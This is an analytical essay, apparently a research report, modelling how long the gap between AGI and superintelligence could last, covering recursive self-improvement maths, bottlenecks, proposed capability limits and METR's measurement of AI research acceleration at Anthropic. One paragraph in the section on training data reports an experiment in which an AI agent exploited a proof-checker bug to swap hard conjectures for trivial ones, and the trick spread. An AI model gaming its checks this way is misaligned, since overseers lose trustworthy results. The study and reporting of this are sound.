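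The evidence from mathematics, programming and vision suggests that AI passes quickly through human levels in abilities that training can easily improve. For judgment, the evidence is one year of modest progress on a few tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. There will at least be a strong incentive to improve AI's judgment. Genewein and colleagues point out that once AI had made other mental work cheap, tasks that still need people would become economic bottlenecks, so there would be more to gain from automating them.

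In AI research, a program can measure within hours whether a new training method is faster, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing.

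## Models of AI that improves AI

People designed every version of every chess engine, and a stronger engine helped them mainly by playing better test games. AI that can do AI research is different because each improvement also adds to the research capacity available for the next one. Economists and AI researchers have built simple mathematical models of this loop, which many of them call recursive self-improvement. Depending on the values assumed, the models give a gap between AGI and superintelligence of a few months to many centuries.

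### How the pace depends on returns to research

Software efficiency, S, measures how much AI work a fixed stock of computers can do. If a new method lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an AI system, S has doubled. The simplest model ties S to I, the total research effort that has gone into AI software so far:

S = I^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. Ho and Whitfill explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that r is 1 if doubling research doubles efficiency, and 2 if doubling research quadruples efficiency. At r = 0.5, research must quadruple to double efficiency.

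Now suppose that AI does all the research and nobody adds more computers. Each doubling of S lets the computers run twice as many AI researchers, so the amount of research done per year grows in proportion to S. The time each doubling takes then follows in four steps:

1. For S to double, total research I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Since I grows by that factor every time, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it.
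3. Twice as many AI researchers are now available to do the work.
4. The doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^((1 − r)/r), times as long as the one before.

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress speeds up. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

Suppose that ten doublings of S, about a thousandfold gain, separate AGI from superintelligence, and that the first takes six months. At r = 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and all ten take about 20 months. At r = 1, each takes six months, and all ten take 5 years. At r = 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the one before, and all ten take about 27 years. At r = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before, and all ten take about 500 years, half of it spent on the tenth doubling.

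In this example, the gap lasts 20 to 100 years only if r is between about 0.59 and 0.73. Anyone who expects the gap to last decades because research gets harder is therefore making a fairly specific claim about r.

The length of the gap also depends on how many doublings it takes, which nobody knows. By the rough conversion used earlier for chess, effective compute grew by a factor of about 10^14, or 46 doublings, while engines went from the level of an average tournament player to a 400-point lead over the best human. Forty-six doublings of S would take 23 years at r = 1 and more than a million years at r = 0.7. At r = 2 they would take less than two years, because the later doublings would take almost no time.

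That last result shows where the model breaks down. By the twentieth doubling at r = 2, efficiency in the model would be doubling in six hours, and it would reach infinity less than a day later. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. He argues that the models leave out the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the successor it builds. Growth can reach infinity only if the generation time falls towards zero. In practice it will probably stop falling at some point, which would end the faster-than-exponential growth.

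A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but it may not lengthen the gap much. If no doubling could take less than a month, ten doublings at r = 2 would take 22 months instead of 20. Forty-six doublings would take almost five years, which is still short compared with the chess record.

Ord also points out that a model of efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. But ten doublings might not be enough, because a thousand times as many systems of ordinary ability might still be unable to outperform a field of experts.

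### Crowding, new computers and a sudden start

Several of the published models use a more general equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−β) × R^λ

Here R is the research effort at a given moment and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much adding effort helps, and is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. The returns to research are r = λ/β.

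In the basic model, λ = 1. In general, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before, so a lower λ makes successive doublings more equal in length. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses λ = 0.4. At r = 0.5, this cuts the time for ten doublings from about 500 years to 23. A gap of 20 to 100 years would then require r to be between about 0.36 and 0.52, so the range of r that gives a gap of decades depends on λ, which is also hard to measure.

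Computing power probably won't stay fixed either. The last column of the table assumes it grows 1.5-fold a year, roughly what better chips would provide if spending stayed flat. The number of AI researchers then keeps rising even when their software improves slowly.

| r | Computing fixed, λ = 1 | Computing fixed, λ = 0.4 | Computing grows 1.5-fold a year, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 months | 2.9 years | 15 months |
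| 1.25 | 2.9 years | 3.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 5 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.825 | 11 years | 6.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 0.7 | 27 years | 9 years | 6.1 years |
| 0.5 | 512 years | 23 years | 13 years |

The 512 years in the table apply only if nobody adds computing power during that time. With modest growth in computing power, the gap is 13 years even at r = 0.5, though it would be longer if superintelligence needs many more than ten doublings.

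All of these figures assume that the first doubling takes six months, which is close to the pace people have managed so far. One common estimate is that efficiency triples every year, which means it doubles about every seven and a half months. Automation could make the first doubling much faster. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, similarly predicts that automated researchers will outnumber the leading human ones by orders of magnitude.

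With λ at 0.4, a thousandfold increase in researchers would immediately make progress about 16 times faster. The first doubling would take 11 or 12 days. Ten doublings would take about seven months at r = 0.7 and 18 months at r = 0.5, with progress slowing throughout. An intelligence explosion could therefore reach superintelligence before it fizzled out. This calculation favors a fast takeoff because it assumes that so many researchers would never run short of computing power for experiments.

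### Estimates of r

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and research effort both triple in a year, r is 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) consider this method rough in *Estimating Idea Production* because it is accurate only when both have been growing steadily. They developed statistical methods that allow for random variation and sudden jumps.

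One of their test cases was Stockfish. From 2013 to 2024, they could track how much less computing the engine needed to reach the same playing strength, including a jump in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. They estimated r at about 0.83. At that value, if Stockfish had been able to do its developers' work on a fixed set of computers, its progress would have slowed, and ten doublings would have taken about 11 years in the basic model.

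Chess may be less favourable than other software. *GATE* takes a value of about 1.25 from the same study as typical of several fields, including computer vision and chess. That value is high enough for progress to speed up, and it would cut the time for ten doublings to about three years.

Forethought's researchers also lean towards values above 1, but are very uncertain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. In the basic model, 0.4 gives about 9,000 years and 3.6 gives about 15 months. Their own model also includes an initial speed-up from automation and a ceiling on how efficient software can become. They estimated a probability of about 60% that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into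 one.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the simple ratio to AI itself in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They take efficiency, the number of researchers and the computing used for experiments to be tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. The best available guess for AI is therefore on the boundary between progress speeding up and slowing down.

These estimates are too imprecise to settle the question. Published figures for the growth of AI software efficiency range from 2.5-fold a year, for the initial training of the largest models, to tenfold a year, for all improvements together. If research effort triples every year, the low figure gives r = 0.83 and the high one gives r = 2.1. In the basic model, the lower r leads to a time of about ten years and the higher r to about 19 months.

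Research effort is at least as hard to measure. For chess engines, Erdil and colleagues ask whether to count only the few teams working on the leading engines or everyone who writes game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count grows much faster because it starts near zero, so it gives a lower r. Counting only researchers also leaves out the computing power used for experiments. When Erdil and colleagues compared measures of effort with measures of progress, they often could not reject the hypothesis that effort had no effect. That hypothesis is implausible, so the result mostly reflects how limited the data are.

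The inputs to research are also changing as AI does more of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. An estimate of r from years when people did nearly all the research may not apply once AI does it.

### The case that the loop is too weak

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this prediction rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. The estimates of r support his criticism because they don't establish that r is above 1, though they don't establish that it is below 1 either. His criticism is therefore a good reason not to be confident of a short gap, but a much weaker reason to expect a long one.

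Many sceptics also argue that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors took an ever-growing research effort. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find too.

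This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in the basic model ideas get harder to find at every value of r. At r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% more research than the one before, but progress still speeds up because the workforce has doubled. Progress slows down only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the one before.

The writer Ramez Naam has made the best-known recent case that the loop of AI improving AI is too weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he concludes that on current data the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He credits his chart of the loop's strength to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which shows how to interpret such a number.

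Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities:

strength of the loop = r × (research gained per point of capability) × (capability gained from better software)

The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of the three terms is above 1. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It sets r to 1 and the last term to 6.5, so a doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The middle term then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

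They roughly estimated the actual figure from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. It was unclear then whether AI sped up engineers at all, but by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

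By these figures, the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger, compared with Naam's 5 to 10. But this result depends heavily on the engineers' estimate of their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. If AI had made the engineers only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, the range that technical workers gave in a METR survey, the loop's strength would be 0.14 to 0.28. It would then need to be about 4 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

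In Smith's summary, Naam also argues that AI automates only short pieces of the research process, citing data from OpenAI. He argues that, because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability should speed up research by less, and faster progress will take exponentially more computing and money. Naam saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, though METR has since attributed most of a speed-up at Anthropic to AI. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and he says he could be wrong.

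Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, takes a similar position. He accepts that AI is already changing research jobs and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but he does not think self-improvement leads to a fast takeoff.

### Replies to the sceptics

Cunningham and colleagues don't expect their result to stay reassuring for long. They expect the middle term to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

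The larger problem is that the calculation describes a period when people still do much of the research. Based on the figures above, doubling software efficiency currently raises research effort by a little under half. Once AI can do all the research, the same doubling lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so effort at least doubles if nothing else is in short supply. The strength of the loop would then depend mainly on r. Measurements of today's loop are therefore better evidence about the years before AGI than about the gap between AGI and superintelligence.

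The models also differ in how many feedback loops they include. Better AI earns more money to buy chips, and it can also help design them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, show that such loops can together overcome diminishing returns even where software improvement alone would not. In a simulation based on recent trends, they assumed full automation of software research and 5% automation of the work in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. For the reason Ord gives, the six-year figure is again a product of the arithmetic rather than a forecast. But their model suggests that r below 1 for software need not mean a slow takeoff.

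According to Smith, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, because researchers can check results and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. He expects AI to match the best human researchers as suddenly as it improved at mathematics, after which algorithms would improve far faster. This is plausible for the parts of research that a program can score, but less convincing for choosing research directions, where feedback can take years.

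Cunningham and colleagues show how that difference could limit an intelligence explosion to a short burst of progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use one unit of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times more efficient, the total computing needed falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Further improvements to the same process can save at most another 0.01 units.

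They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising AI software and other tasks with checkable answers, while its broader abilities improve much more slowly. This would shorten the gap only if the gains spread to its other abilities, because superintelligence requires nearly all of them. They think the gains could spread, for example if a narrow system discovered algorithms that let models learn from very little experience.

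### How *AI 2027* fits a century of research into months

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), reaches a short gap by a different method, which does not rely on a single value of r. For each stage between a superhuman programmer and superintelligence, its takeoff supplement estimates how long people would need to do the research by themselves, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

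The scenario starts with an AI that matches the best human programmers in AI research, but works faster and more cheaply. The second AI matches the best researchers at every part of the job, and the third is vastly better than they are. The last is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The table gives the supplement's central figures. The calendar times come from a simple calculation that assumes the speed-up grows at a steady percentage rate as the research in each stage proceeds.

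| Stage | Research time for people alone | Speed-up at start and end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer to researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 5 months |
| Researcher to vastly better researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| Vastly better researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

In *AI 2027*, research that would take humans a total of 118 years takes about ten months. *AI 2027* accepts that the distance to superintelligence is enormous, much as the chess argument does, and its gap is short entirely because the AI researchers work so fast. The history of chess engines can't be used to test that assumption about speed, because human programmers did the work throughout.

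The speed-ups are the weakest part of the method, since nobody has observed AI research at 250 times its normal pace. If the speed-up stopped at 25 times, the same research would take about five years. If it never rose above 5 times, the research would take 24 years, a little longer than chess engines took in the popular count. Anything that keeps AI researchers waiting, such as experiments that take weeks to run, could therefore lengthen the model's estimate from months to decades.

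Naam objects that AI progress has already fallen behind the scenario. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the scenario implies AI can complete tasks over 100 times longer than those it completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. This is evidence against the scenario's dates, but it bears less directly on how long the later stages would take once AI could do the work of a good researcher.

### A much shorter distance

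Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that getting from AGI to superintelligence could take very little research. In his essay series *Foom & Doom* (2025), he predicts that large language models will not become superintelligent and that a new method, closer to the way the brain learns, will eventually replace them. He guesses that once an AI built with that method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of further research. By comparison, the 118 years of research in *AI 2027* would amount to several hundred thousand person-years if a few thousand people did it.

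Byrnes argues that language models can be useful well before they can work things out for themselves, because they learn by imitating human writing. An AI that did not imitate people would have to discover everything on its own, so by the time it could do anything useful, it would already have most of what it needed to go far beyond people. In terms of the basic model, Byrnes expects less than one doubling, compared with ten in the worked example, so r hardly matters.

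AlphaZero fits this description well, since it had no human games to copy and passed through the whole human range in a single training run. The learning programs that led up to it fit less well, because they stayed in the human range for years, with few people working on them, before someone found a version that surpassed the best human players in an afternoon.

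## Bottlenecks that could stretch the gap to decades

The models that give a gap of months assume that AI researchers can get other inputs, such as chips, electricity and experimental results, about as fast as they can use them. A bottleneck is an input to progress that more or better AI researchers cannot quickly supply. Most proposed bottlenecks would probably add years to the gap between AGI and superintelligence. The gap would last decades only if several bottlenecks acted together, or if governments and companies deliberately held AI back.

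### Four routes to superintelligence and what could slow them

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. AI could advance along all of them at once, and progress on one can help the others.

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more chips, as companies have done for a decade. Nobody knows how much each further increase will improve the models' abilities. Genewein and colleagues give chess engines as an example of systems that get better with more computing, but they add that blind search fails even in chess, where strong engines depend on selecting which moves to ignore.

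New methods could extend or replace today's approach, in which a company trains a large neural network and then freezes its weights. Many researchers are working on models that keep learning after training. It is much harder to forecast when someone will invent a completely new kind of model, or what it will be able to do.

Large groups of AGIs could outperform any single member, just as a research institute can solve problems that no one scientist could. Such groups are easy to enlarge because each new member is a copy of a program. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that, by an upper estimate, nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they all run on cheap models. It is still unclear how much a group gains when its members all think alike.

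AI can recursively improve itself through better code and chip designs, data that one generation produces for the next, and specialisation within groups of AIs. AlphaZero improved through data alone, by training on games it played against itself.

Genewein and colleagues also list seven frictions that could slow these pathways, and they consider the size of each an open question. The middle column below uses their matching where they give one.

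| Friction | Pathways it would slow most | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data runs out | Scaling | Simulations and data from AI's own work |
| Money, chips and power grow too slowly | Scaling, groups, self-improvement | Revenue from AI, more efficient chips and software |
| Today's neural networks reach a ceiling | Scaling | New methods |
| Research gets harder | New methods, self-improvement | Many more AI researchers |
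| AI cannot form new concepts | Scaling, self-improvement | Learning from the physical world, large groups |
| Nobody can measure superhuman ability well | Scaling, self-improvement | AI that builds and checks tests |
| Governments or companies slow AI down | All four | Competition between countries and companies |

High-quality text for training AI may run out later this decade. Models trained repeatedly on AI-written text can get worse, but a company can use extra computing power to have its AI improve each answer before the next model is trained on it. This works best where a program can check whether an answer is good.

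Even then, the checking can go wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A self-improvement loop that rewarded such proofs would make the agents better at cheating rather than at mathematics. If people had to inspect every round to prevent this, their reading speed would limit how fast the loop could run.

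The growing difficulty of research seems a smaller obstacle once AI does the thinking. Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up the pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. People need years to train as researchers, but Genewein and colleagues think a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones, though these researchers would still need to run experiments.

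### Computing power for experiments

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips. Each project takes one researcher four weeks, two for thinking and programming and two for running experiments on 100 chips. Each researcher finishes 13 projects a year, so the company finishes 13,000. On average, half of its chips are busy.

The company then adds AI researchers, each as good as its human ones, until it has a million researchers in total, but it buys no more chips for experiments. Its 100,000 chips, running day and night, can handle 26,000 projects a year. A thousand times as many researchers therefore finish only twice as many projects, and they spend nearly all their time waiting for chips.

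The example assumes that no amount of thinking can replace an experiment. Economists often use a more flexible formula:

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here R is research output, L is the number of researchers and K is the computing power for experiments, all relative to today. The higher ρ (rho) is, the more easily researchers and computing can replace each other. The table shows what happens if L grows a thousandfold and K stays at 1.

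| ρ | How easily researchers replace computing | Growth in research output |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | With difficulty | 2 times |
| 0 (where the formula becomes √(L × K)) | Moderately | 32 times |
| 0.5 | Easily | 266 times |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure how easily researchers and computing replace each other, using data from four AI companies. One version of the analysis found that they do so fairly easily. Another version, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models, found that they do not. The disagreement is largely about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models.

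The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose better hypotheses and learn more from each result. For the company in the example to work a thousand times faster, each project would have to use a five-hundredth of the computing, or one chip for about three days instead of 100 chips for two weeks. That might be enough to test a small idea, but not to show whether a method works in the largest models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that much recent progress came from methods that save more computing as models grow, which small experiments could easily miss. A speed-up well above two but far below a thousand therefore seems most likely.

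Even if AI research went twice as fast, the gap might not last decades. AI software efficiency now doubles about every seven and a half months. At a steady rate twice as fast, ten doublings would take about three years and 46 would take about 14 years. For the gap to last longer, ideas would have to get harder to find (a low r, in the terms used earlier) faster than new chips could compensate.

### Chips, power and money

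The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly, but more slowly than in 2023. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, a 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, after the release of ChatGPT and a new Nvidia chip. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

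The capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while computing power rose 2.6-fold, as Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If this continues, the number of AI researchers a company can run will grow faster than the computing power for their experiments, which would worsen the shortage in the example.

Money could become the tighter limit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year, it would pass $10 trillion a year within about four years, close to a tenth of the world economy. Its growth must slow well before then unless AI makes the economy much larger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that five of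 the largest technology companies were already on course to invest more in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in.

On the other hand, investors have reasons to keep paying. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. That should keep revenue rising, although researchers can't use the chips that are serving customers.

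Electricity supply grows far more slowly than chip sales. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. The agency says slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment limit growth. Projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and developers will not build all of them.

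Doubling in about five years means growth of roughly 15% a year. At 2.5-fold a year, the computing power of new chips would grow almost 40-fold in four years. If the agency is right about electricity, most of that growth would have to come from chips that do more computing per watt. So far the limits have not stopped companies from building larger sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

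Suppose superintelligence needs a thousand times as much effective compute as the first AGI. If effective compute grew only through better chips, at 1.5-fold a year, reaching that level would take 17 years. If software also kept improving threefold a year, it would take less than five. Limits on chips, power and money could therefore stretch the gap to decades, but probably only if software progress slowed sharply too.

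These limits would also restrict large groups of AIs less than ever larger models. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, even if spending doesn't grow. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If many AGIs together can amount to a superintelligence, cheaper copies may be enough to produce one.

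### Learning that takes years

More chips do not help when a result takes years to appear. Chemical reactions and living organisms run at their own speed, and nobody can simulate the most complex of them precisely enough to avoid the wait. Suppose a team of experts needs ten years to develop a treatment, four for design and analysis and six to see how patients do. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence requires a system to be at least ten times faster than the experts, so the AI would have to finish within one year, cutting the six-year wait by at least five years.

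An AI could avoid some of the waiting in biology, for instance by picking a treatment that works the first time. Having to wait for the remaining experiments would not mean that it lacked intelligence. If it outperformed whole research fields in every other way, it would be superintelligent in any useful sense, and the phrase "virtually all" in the definition allows for that exception. Slow biology experiments therefore mostly delay what a superintelligence can achieve, rather than its arrival.

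Slow feedback would delay superintelligence if AI had to learn from that feedback to become superintelligent. It may take ten years to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing. If each generation of AI had to see how its choices turned out before people could train a better successor, three generations would take 30 years. This seems to me the most direct way a technical bottleneck could produce a gap of decades.

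But I doubt AI would need so much slow feedback. Human scientists can develop good judgment after seeing only a few long projects through. AI can also learn from the records of past research, and a million copies could try different directions at the same time, so they would all learn a great deal from one ten-year wait.

Genewein and colleagues describe a deeper version of the problem, which they call the abstraction barrier. They consider a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but limited to scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. If AI can only recombine existing human ideas, superintelligence might require it to form new ones from observation and test them against the physical world. Progress would then depend on the speed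 of experiments.

Nobody has tried this with a model at today's scale, and the mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't settle the question, since mathematics requires no measurements. Genewein and colleagues think the barrier, even if real, might limit only individual AIs. A large group of AGIs could still become superintelligent through its size and speed.

### Organisations and adoption

New technology spreads slowly through the economy, which is a familiar reason to expect gradual change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects appear. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related case in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which classes AI with electricity and the internet as a technology that can transform society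 and still be "normal".

Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and so shorten the delay. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give more weight to the speed of research, and argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

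Neither view implies much about the length of the gap. The gap ends when a superintelligence first exists, even if most hospitals and courts take another twenty years to reorganise themselves to use it. The survey of AI researchers put the full automation of labour 69 years after machines that outperform people at every task, and some of that difference presumably reflects this kind of delay.

Slow adoption would delay superintelligence only indirectly. AI companies would have less revenue to spend on chips and less data on how their models perform in real jobs. But they can use their own models as soon as they have trained them, without waiting for hospitals or courts to change.

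Kapoor and colleagues also have evidence unrelated to adoption. They had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. If AI remained this weak at open-ended research after reaching the human level in most other things, self-improvement would be slow. Such results go out of date quickly, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

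Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study that estimated r for Stockfish, writes in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that he expects AI to need decades before it can do all the work people now do remotely on computers. He doubts that automated research on software could bring that date much closer, because AI progress also depends on growth in computing power and data.

Erdil's timeline is mostly about when AGI will arrive, so it doesn't directly imply a long gap afterwards. But progress could still depend on physical inputs after AGI. Suppose superintelligence needs a thousand times as many chips, which is about ten doublings. If factories and power supplies could double only every three years, that would take 30 years. If AGI helped build them and cut the doubling time to one year, it would take ten. The need for physical inputs therefore supports a gap of decades only if AGI does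 little to speed up construction and manufacturing.

### Deliberate slowdown

Nobody tried to hold chess engines back, so their history offers no evidence about how long a deliberate slowdown of AI could last. By late 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies were openly proposing one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on these limits and to show that their safeguards are adequate before each increase in capability.

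Such limits need a measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity a week or so earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower values. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would promise not to let its models' perplexity fall below a certain value until it could understand and monitor them well enough.

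Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, because he wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he argued that a limit based on perplexity has drawbacks. Companies measure perplexity before the reinforcement learning stage of training, so a company that had reached its limit could keep improving its models in that stage. The limit would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

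Laws might also limit the pace of research itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Outsiders would need a way to check that companies complied. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of the company's AI research that AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures.

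Requiring safety research before AI passes set capability limits could easily make the gap last decades. If there were ten limits between AGI and superintelligence, and companies needed two years of safety research to pass each one, the gap would last 20 years even if the engineering were easy. The length of the gap would then result from a choice, so it wouldn't be evidence that general intelligence is as hard to improve as chess ability.

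Keeping everyone to the limits for that long would be difficult. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, so American rules would cover most of this computing power. But a sevenfold lead amounts to only about ten months of growth if effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a slowdown in one country alone probably could not add decades to the gap. Genewein and colleagues think that economic and military competition may make international agreement unrealistic, but that a large accident could turn the public and governments against further scaling.

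## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The gap between AGI and superintelligence will depend largely on how much AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Until late 2026, most of the evidence came from AI companies' own accounts and from surveys of people who use AI at work. In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate based on Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. The estimate has wide margins of error, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

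### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work done at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October by a team equal to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

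METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The data include models that Anthropic never released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated these models by the day most Anthropic employees could first use them. METR did not ask to try the models itself.

dprkay (2026), in a series of LessWrong comments titled *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The newer trend is 29 points a year, which implies that the older one was about 15.

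| What METR estimated | Pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment for well-specified tasks | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

The bottom of the second range, 1.1, would mean Anthropic had hardly sped up. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' are, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone may be the better guide.

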